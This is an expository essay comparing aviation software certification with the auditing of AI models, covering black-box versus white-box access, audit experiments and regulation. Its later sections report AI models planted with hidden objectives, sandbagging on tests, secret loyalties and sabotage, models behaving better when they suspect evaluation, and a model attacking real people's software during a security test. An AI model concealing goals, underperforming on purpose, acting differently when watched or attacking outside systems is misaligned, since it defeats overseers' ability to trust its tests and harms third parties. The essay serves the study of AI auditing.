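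The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a learned component, but it did not raise the hardest questions. At level D, Collins did not have to find a substitute for structural coverage. The task was also unusually easy to check, because a tester can use the original algorithm, if it is reliable, to calculate the expected output for as many inputs as time allows. EASA's concept paper makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate model, and allows all their test data to come from that model. A network that finds runways in photographs has no such reference, so people have to supply the right answers.

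### ACAS X and its lookup tables

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The 2018 standard for the airliner version, DO-385, uses lookup tables. Engineers calculate in advance how good each possible advisory would be in a very large number of encounters, and the system looks up the values during flight. Writing about AI sometimes describes ACAS X as a neural network already in use on aircraft, but this seems to be a misunderstanding.

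The tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers at Stanford University trained small neural networks to approximate the tables for ACAS Xu, a version for drones. Other researchers then adopted 45 of these networks, which are still called ACAS Xu, as a standard test for tools that prove properties of neural networks. The networks do not appear to have replaced the tables in any approved system.

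The difference matters for certification. An engineer can check each entry in a table against the calculation that produced it, as with the horn's 800 volumes. A network that approximates the table may be slightly wrong for any input, and a correct output for one input does not guarantee a correct output for another.

### Evidence about the process or about the finished model

The FAA has a more basic objection to ED-324 than its lateness. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worries that ED-324 emphasizes how developers work over evaluation of the model they deploy. The FAA has instead described six characteristics to industry, and it expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples here apply the six characteristics to the invented runway finder.

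| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data | Distance between the predicted and labelled corners |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the network reports for a runway in daylight, and for a motorway in fog |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average error on new approaches |
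| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the outputs are | 99% confidence that the error is below two metres |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of a predicted corner when the picture gets slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Pictures for every combination of distance, height and light |

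A good argument for this approach is that a developer can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network, and only the finished network will fly. Even with conventional software, nobody knows exactly how much each activity in DO-178B contributes to safety, as Rushby complained. A new standard consisting mostly of activities could have the same defect, without decades of safe flying to compensate for it.

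The committee argues that because nobody can directly understand a trained model's design or trace it to the functions it serves, controlling its development is a way to limit errors and unintended behaviour. It also favours this approach because objectives that become stricter with the severity of a failure keep the effort in proportion, and because the new standard leaves the existing ones for systems, software and hardware unchanged. The committee denies that it neglects results and describes its approach as performance-based. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) makes a stronger case for examining development, saying that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

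The ED-324 and FAA positions overlap. ED-324 includes verifying the trained model and its implementation. The FAA's first five characteristics mostly describe how the model behaves when it runs, but the sixth concerns the development data, which a tester can't judge from the model's outputs.

The runway with the painted marking shows why checking outputs is not enough. The marking may appear in ordinary daylight, well inside the operating domain. If the test pictures include no such runway, or if the same people mislabelled them in the same way, the network will still score well on precision, expected error and sensitivity. A review of the labelling might find the mistake. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour would not cover this failure, because it applies only to inputs from outside the domain. DO-178C's idea of an unintended function is wider and includes silencing the horn in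 response to the special number, which is a valid input.

Process evidence cannot show that training worked, and it may be unavailable if a company buys a network from a supplier that will not disclose its data. A regulator that relied mainly on the finished model could consider such a network, though the FAA's requirement for complete data would probably still cause difficulty.

### Overarching properties

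The FAA and NASA are also considering an approach that would not prescribe a particular process. A developer would argue that the product has three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the aircraft and the people using it need.
- Correctness: the product does what its definition says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

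The landing gear horn can illustrate all three. The rule that the horn sounds only when a thrust lever is at idle fails on intent, because the horn stays silent in a gusty landing with the gear up. The program that ignores the right lever fails on correctness. The branch that silences the horn fails on innocuity. Innocuity largely overlaps with DO-178C's treatment of unintended functions.

In the FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to neural networks. They had already tried it on a level D function, whose failure would have only minor consequences. For a harder test, they invented a system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, a neural network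 estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. The system has two versions, only one of which allows a pilot to take over.

For each property, the researchers build a structured argument that connects facts about the network, such as its accuracy, robustness and the data used to develop it, to the hazards identified in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. They consider analysing a model on its own insufficient, because the danger depends on how other equipment uses its output. A two-metre error might be harmless in a display but serious in a steering command.

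Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because the same weights contribute to wanted and unwanted behaviour, so an engineer has no separate branch to remove. Designers can instead limit the effects from outside the network. Paul and colleagues write requirements to deal with unpredictable behaviour by the network, including one for the flight management system that receives its output. For example, that system might have to reject any estimate that places the aircraft ten metres to one side of its position a tenth of a second earlier. This would stop a sudden error but not a slow drift towards the edge of the runway.

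The researchers assumed level A to make the analysis more demanding. The FAA states that the report is not its policy, and the researchers describe the results as promising but say the method needs further work before it is robust and practical at every level of criticality. The method also leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer can check DO-178C's objectives one by one, but under overarching properties the reviewer has to decide whether a chain of reasoning about a particular network is convincing, and there is not yet an approved level A case to compare it with.

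## What access to a model's internals adds to AI evaluation

Aviation regulators are starting with learned components that do one narrow job, such as finding a runway. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, accept almost any text and can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer. In the United States and the European Union, no authority has to approve such a model before its release. The developer tests it and often invites outside organisations to test it too. The access the developer gives these organisations partly determines what they can find.

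### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the evaluator's choice | Test sets and attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better estimates of how often the model would give a rare answer |
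| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Automated searches for failures, interpretability, and tests for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its cause and choosing better tests |

Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, since an evaluator could read all the training records without seeing the weights. A developer can let evaluators run white-box methods on its servers without giving them a copy of the model.

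*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as another part of access. Its category of black-box access can include the model's chain of thought, which is the text in which it reasons before answering, and versions of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Two black-box evaluations can therefore differ greatly in what the evaluators saw.

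Most third-party evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes the appeal of black-box methods partly to competition, which makes companies more secretive about their data and designs.

### The case that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Evaluators can miss a rare failure, as a tester would miss the number that silences the landing gear horn. Without further assumptions, no finite set of queries can rule out such a failure.

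Querying a system also tests all its parts at once. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined it or a separate filter may have blocked it, and the difference matters if someone later removes the filter. Asking the model why it gave an answer doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of trying many changes. An evaluator with white-box access can also alter the model's activations directly and check whether small alterations produce harmful outputs. Finding none is evidence about how the model behaves on many inputs that nobody thought to test. A harmful output is harder to interpret, because there may be no real input that produces those activations.

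Further training can reveal whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures.

Their example of interpretability concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query a model has to collect examples and look for a pattern to find out whether it adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Access to the model's activations lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has probably not recorded the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them.

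This would be good evidence, but it is hard to obtain. A better classifier might succeed where one fails, and even a successful classifier shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it when answering.

Researchers with access to widely used training data found hateful material and child abuse material that others had overlooked. With documentation of the tests a developer has already run, an auditor can concentrate on what those tests did not cover.

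Most of the evidence in the paper supports the claim that internal access helps evaluators find failures. The evidence gives much less support to the stronger claim that internal access can show no failures remain. That would require a thorough explanation of how a large model works, which Casper and colleagues call an open challenge.

### The case for black-box audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of black-box audits. The same audit works on models of any design and remains usable when the developer changes the training method. It costs less than other kinds of audit, so auditors can repeat it often. They can run it before release and test situations that have not yet occurred. It also exposes few trade secrets.

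One argument is that a model's outputs can be stronger evidence of a problem than its training data or internals. A harmful answer to an auditor's query proves that the model can produce such answers. An unbalanced training set or a suspicious pattern of activations is less conclusive, because it may have no effect on what the model does.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption, so anyone who wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous instructions in response to at most one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. An auditor who presumes that the model complies would keep that presumption after 100 requests without a failure. If the auditor instead presumes that it does not comply, the developer needs about 4,600 requests without a failure to show compliance with 99% confidence,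 using the same calculation as for software.

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, but that this is not always enough. Black-box access can't show what the developer intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur do not think auditors usually need full access to everything involved in training.

Their position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. The two sides disagree mainly about how often an audit needs more than queries, which depends on what the auditor is looking for. Queries work well for questions about average behaviour, such as whether a hiring tool favours one group of applicants, but they are much less suitable for finding rare or hidden behaviour.

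### Experiments with planted behaviours

Researchers can compare auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even when it had learned that the grades were wrong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

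Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This fits the argument for deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have failed for other reasons. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

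Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search were key to the agents' success. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may not apply to other models.

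*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison, and its results are less favourable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the overall results.

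| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the beginnings of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

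Other white-box tools did better than honesty steering. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

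One behaviour was a tendency to criticise proposed AI regulations. In one group of models, the investigator found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which identified features related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of two black-box helpers, the investigator found it in 15 attempts.

These scores depend on the investigator as well as the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not see the connection and asked general questions about coding. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. The black-box helpers also had access that members of the public often lack, because many chat services do not let users write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the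 user's side of the conversation.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, and its partners studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests than they could. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average.

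The team then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But such training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging, though it is less reliable for detecting it.

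Black-box methods also failed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where auditors missed a model's planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served. They succeeded in an easier test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and each of two harmless ones. A researcher then correctly classified all five in less than two hours. Using only the agent's reports and scores, the researcher would have identified just one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the clearest evidence.

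These experiments suggest that black-box audits can find behaviour that a model does not conceal, but are much less reliable when the model conceals it. White-box tools only sometimes help auditors find concealed behaviour. Researchers planted the behaviour in every experiment, and problems that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

### When a model may know it is being tested

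A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, can make it behave differently. Conventional software can cause the same problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is being tested, t its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The test measures

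a·t + (1 − a)·u

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there will be close to u. Suppose u is 10%, t is zero and a is 96%. The measured failure rate will then be 0.4%, about one twenty-fifth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

The 96% figure comes from a test that UK AISI ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), which summarises UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, which is weaker than believing that it was. It may have decided that the situation was real, or behaved the same way in either case. The figure therefore shows that such thoughts could have affected nearly every run of that test,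 but not how much they changed the results.

To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that belief. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which removing the parts of its reasoning that mentioned being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

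A simpler method is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

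*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that if models behave better when they suspect a test, an absence of failures is weaker evidence of safety. Failures still count when a model suspects a test. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

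Information from the developer can help evaluators reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code used in real deployments. An AI judge then tried to tell the auditor's test conversations from real ones. In tests of cheating, this outside-the-box access raised the share of test conversations that the judge mistook for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%, a large improvement to a black-box test.

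### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers usually release an important model with a system card, which reports the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's 2026 cards combined behavioural tests with evidence from the models' activations. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is a white-box version of the experiment on o3, and it doesn't require the model to write that it may be being tested.

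An evaluator who reads only a model's chain of thought can miss most of its awareness of being tested. In Mythos Preview, researchers found evaluation awareness in the chain of thought at a rate of 0.8%, and used the activations to detect unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%.

The card for Mythos 5.2 describes a more elaborate method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test conversation, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects test awareness to a particular choice the tested model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations reached this score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The article also criticises the card for offering almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which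 direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the behavioural results for test awareness.

Evaluation awareness has already limited what outside evaluators would conclude. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

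The *Risk Report* also relies on evidence from outside the model. It gives four reasons for thinking that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment in all situations. Only one is the assessment of the models themselves, while the others concern earlier models, deliberately flawed training experiments, and how Anthropic trained the current models. An outside evaluator would need training records to check much of this argument.

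Incidents can also change an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cites greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Limits of internal evidence

Evaluators need tools to interpret activations, and any of these tools can give wrong results. For example, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be incomplete. Casper and colleagues argue strongly for white-box access, but they also describe interpretability methods as imperfect.

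In the sandbagging exercise, one probe correctly pointed to deception in a sandbagging model, but harmless habits in other models, such as using too many double negatives, also set off the probes. The team could not easily tell how to adjust the probes or what a high score meant, so it was unsure when to trust them. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

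Changing activations to suppress evaluation awareness has a similar weakness. If a model behaves worse afterwards, it may have been behaving well only because it suspected a test. Or the change may have disturbed something else, such as the model's caution. Researchers can compare the effect with that of unrelated changes of the same size, but this does not rule out every side effect.

Behavioural tests can check some internal findings. If a probe suggests that a model favours one company's products, an evaluator can ask the model for recommendations and count how often it picks that company. It is much harder to check a finding that the model is hiding something in every test the evaluator can run.

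Deeper access also creates a security risk, because someone with enough information about activations or word probabilities could work out parts of a model's design or even some of its weights. Casper and colleagues think developers can limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, having auditors work in secure rooms, and using confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Charnock and colleagues add that arranging such access takes staff time and may delay a release.

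### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations and may request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Act's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets out more detailed expectations for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues explain that signatories must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but the code does not specify which kinds of access each requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for best practice, grey-box access with substantial information for the state of the art, and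 white-box access with comprehensive information for more innovative methods. This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious weaknesses.

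Under the code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations and gradients. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the developer can show that those evaluators don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is reasonable. If a developer needed white-box methods to reach a conclusion about safety, an outsider with only black-box access can't properly check that conclusion.

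American state laws contain less about access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require developers to give those evaluators any particular level of access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

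## Whether the avionics precedent applies to AI evaluation

Some researchers who compare AI with aircraft software argue that a regulator could certify an AI system from its outputs alone, while others argue that aviation shows why outputs are not enough. They disagree partly because calling input-output evaluation "independent of the implementation" can mean either that the same test works on any system or that a pass deserves the same confidence whatever is inside the system.

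### Two meanings of implementation independence

A test is portable if testers can run it unchanged on systems built in different ways. Cen and Alur attribute this advantage to black-box audits, which they call "agnostic to the underlying AI mechanisms". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same advantage for robots, cars and aircraft, and adds that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

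Most requirements-based tests are portable too. A test that sets the altitude to 600 feet, one thrust lever to idle and the nose leg to unlocked can run on any program that takes those inputs and outputs a horn signal, including a neural network. The exceptions are tests of low-level requirements, which describe one design. For example, a test that checks the value "gear safe" can't run on a program that has no such value.

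Confidence is portable if passing a set of tests justifies the same belief about every system that passes. Under DO-178C, confidence from passing tests is not portable at levels A to C. Suppose two horn programs pass the same 50 tests, but one contains a branch that silences the horn. The tests run every statement of the clean program, so its developer has no gap to explain. For the other program, the coverage tool lists a line that never ran, and the developer cannot claim compliance until someone resolves it. At level D, which requires no structural coverage, the two programs would have the same standing.

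Hayhurst and colleagues give the limits of statistics as one reason for relying on coverage. They write that the usual statistical methods of quality control work well for physical devices but do not apply to software, so drawing conclusions without testing every input is "fraught with danger".

For claims about failure rates, confidence from testing almost carries over from one kind of system to another. The rule that 4,600 failure-free trials support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 applies to both the horn program and a neural network. But a system that remembers earlier inputs or recognises tests may violate the rule's assumptions, and a tester who sees only outputs may not be able to tell. Even claims about failure rates therefore depend on some knowledge of the implementation.

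While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since one input can run all of a neural network's code. But auditors who want white-box access mostly want the weights and activations, which reveal much more about a network than its code does.

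### Certifying a system from its outputs

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes aviation as the model for a certificate that requires no access to a system's internals. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations it applies to, which for a car's emergency braking system might be glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. A tester takes pictures that the system classifies correctly, varies each one at random within that range, and uses the system's confidence scores to estimate how often a variation would cause an error. The system gets the certificate if the upper limit on the estimated failure rate is no higher than the regulator's figure.

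The proposal would make regulators state publicly how much risk they accept, and other testers could repeat the procedure. Levy and Perl also state that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range.

Their reading of aviation is less convincing. They treat the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as proof that regulators can verify numerical safety thresholds for highly complex systems, and they propose replacing structural inspection with sampling. But the limit applies to aircraft functions, and aviation has no matching numerical test for the software behind them. Developers inspect the software's structure partly because sampling is weak.

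Sampling is no easier for a neural network. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of t and 99% confidence, the number of pictures required is

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

In the braking example, the failure probability must be no more than one in a billion. Even if no variation caused an error, t could not exceed that limit, which makes n about 2.3 billion billion. Testing that many pictures at a million a second would take 73,000 years. Counting failures is more efficient at such low rates, but it would still take 4.6 billion independent pictures without a failure.

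The method also assumes that the confidence scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores do not, which often happens when testers add random typos to a language model's input. On networks of about 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact answer, which researchers could calculate for networks of that size. This is accurate enough for failure rates of several per cent, but not to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. Because the procedure starts from pictures that the system classifies correctly, it does not count a pedestrian missed in the original picture as a failure.

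Such a certificate could still be useful for moderate failure rates under known conditions. Critical uses need much lower rates, which present the same difficulty here as in statistical testing of flight software.

### The argument from precedent

The case against relying on outputs alone has four steps:

1. Tests derived from a specification can miss behaviour that the implementation contains.
2. Finding such behaviour takes knowledge of the implementation.
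3. AI systems have less complete specifications than avionics software.
4. Therefore, passing input-output tests does not by itself assure an AI system for critical use.

This argument is a reconstruction. Engineers and AI researchers have defended its premises separately, but the combination is new, as are the unattributed objections and replies below.

The claim that tests can miss behaviour is the easiest to defend. A million random tests would probably miss the branch that silences the horn. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a similar result for AI models with an internal switch that changes what they do. The switch is on for a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in service. The switch may have no malicious purpose. For example, a self-driving car may drive badly in snow and have been tested in very little of it.

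Compare a safe model with one that fails whenever the switch is on. After m random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in service will have, for at least one of these models, an expected error of at least

(δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the switch is on for one test input in a million but one input in ten in service. Then 100,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points, which is large given that the true failure rate is either zero or 10%. With 10 million tests, this minimum falls almost to zero, because the switch will probably have come on several times. The proof concerns the worst case, in which the two models behave identically whenever the switch is off. It does not show how many real models are like this.

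Testers can sometimes find hidden behaviour without knowledge of the implementation. Black-box tests of the satellite's software found several errors, and in the largest audit experiment the best black-box tools did better than the white-box ones. Without that knowledge, however, testers usually cannot tell which behaviour their tests have left out.

Suppose the horn program stores only a scrambled version of the special number, produced by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program scrambles each number that arrives from the data network and silences the horn if the result matches. A black-box tester would have little chance of finding the number. An engineer who read the code might not be able to work out the number either, but would see the branch that silences the horn and could remove it.

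Srivastava proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a model can similarly hide unsafe behaviour from evaluators who do not know the secret. But a neural network need not have a separate branch for an engineer to notice, so access to its weights might not help as much as access to the horn's code.

Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator would need to estimate the failure rate with a probe that reads the model's internal state. About 62,000 samples are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence if the probe is right 90% of the time whether the switch is on or off. If it is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to nearly a million.

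This is weaker support for white-box access than it seems, because only the white-box evaluator in the proof may use inputs from deployment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a black-box evaluator who had the same inputs and could recognise a harmful output would need only about 740 samples. Much of the advantage therefore comes from knowing how people will use the model.

### How complete the specifications are

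The premise about specifications is true of general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI safety practice with the engineering of systems such as flight controls. They divide that engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. Write the system requirements.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Write the safety requirements.
5. Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard.
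6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Implement the system and verify it.
8. Build an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence justifies the safety claim.

The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly do the first five, because it does not know where people will use the model. The next two are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working through the whole process for a set of representative applications.

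Some narrow AI systems are exceptions. The network that suggests cruising altitudes replaced an existing algorithm that specifies the right output for every input, which is a more complete specification than most conventional software has. Avionics requirements can also be badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

A weak specification makes a pass less informative, because the tests check less of what matters. It would also make structural coverage less useful, even if someone found a good measure of it for neural networks, because an evaluator who found an untested part of a model would have no requirement to compare it with.

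The conclusion still holds for critical uses, but it is limited. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) "deliver very low confidence". They mainly propose surrounding the model with other components that engineers can assure. The argument does not show that the missing evidence must come from inside the model.

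### Showing that a system can do something and showing that it never will

Testers who see a model write a program that breaks into a secure computer know that it can, but they can't rule out that ability because the model failed 1,000 times. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing all 1,000 tests, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once if someone runs it 100,000 times.

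A single success shows that a model can do a task, provided the model didn't guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or see the solution in its training data. To claim that the model usually succeeds, testers need a success rate, which they can estimate from a moderate number of trials.

The committee behind DO-178B added structural coverage analysis to help support a claim of absence, namely that the software has no unintended functions. Safety claims about AI are often claims of absence too, for example that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon or that it will never sabotage its user's work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that red-teamers can find unsafe behaviour but may miss serious failures. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its safety measures within a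 day.

In practice, people often accept a system that fails rarely enough instead of one that never fails, so the question becomes how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without intervention by the safety driver would show that an autonomous car probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the usual calculation, the confidence in that claim is only about 63%, and 99% confidence would require 4.6 million miles without intervention. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is of little use if an attacker chooses the inputs.

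### Objections from avionics practice

One objection is that the evidence for structural coverage is too weak to make it a model for AI. Studies disagree about whether higher coverage means better fault detection, and nobody has isolated its effect on aircraft safety. This weakens the appeal to precedent and is a good reason not to demand coverage figures for AI systems. But it does not make passing a test more convincing, because black-box tests would miss the number that silences the horn whether or not coverage finds many faults in other programs.

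Another objection is that neural networks have no equivalent of the branches that coverage tools inspect. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) accepts that the usual process breaks down when engineers cannot turn requirements into explicit lines of code. But if coverage cannot reveal a network's unintended behaviour, testers have lost a source of evidence and still need to find out whether the network has any.

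*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) applies the precedent to the documents a company writes to govern a model's behaviour, instead of to the model itself. One example is a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Zietsman accepts that aviation's structural requirements do not transfer to AI systems because, in his view, these systems are non-deterministic. He thinks each document should link its claims to evidence, specify what evidence would be sufficient and say when someone must review it. He has developed a framework for checking such documents, and reports that 37% of those examined fell below its threshold.

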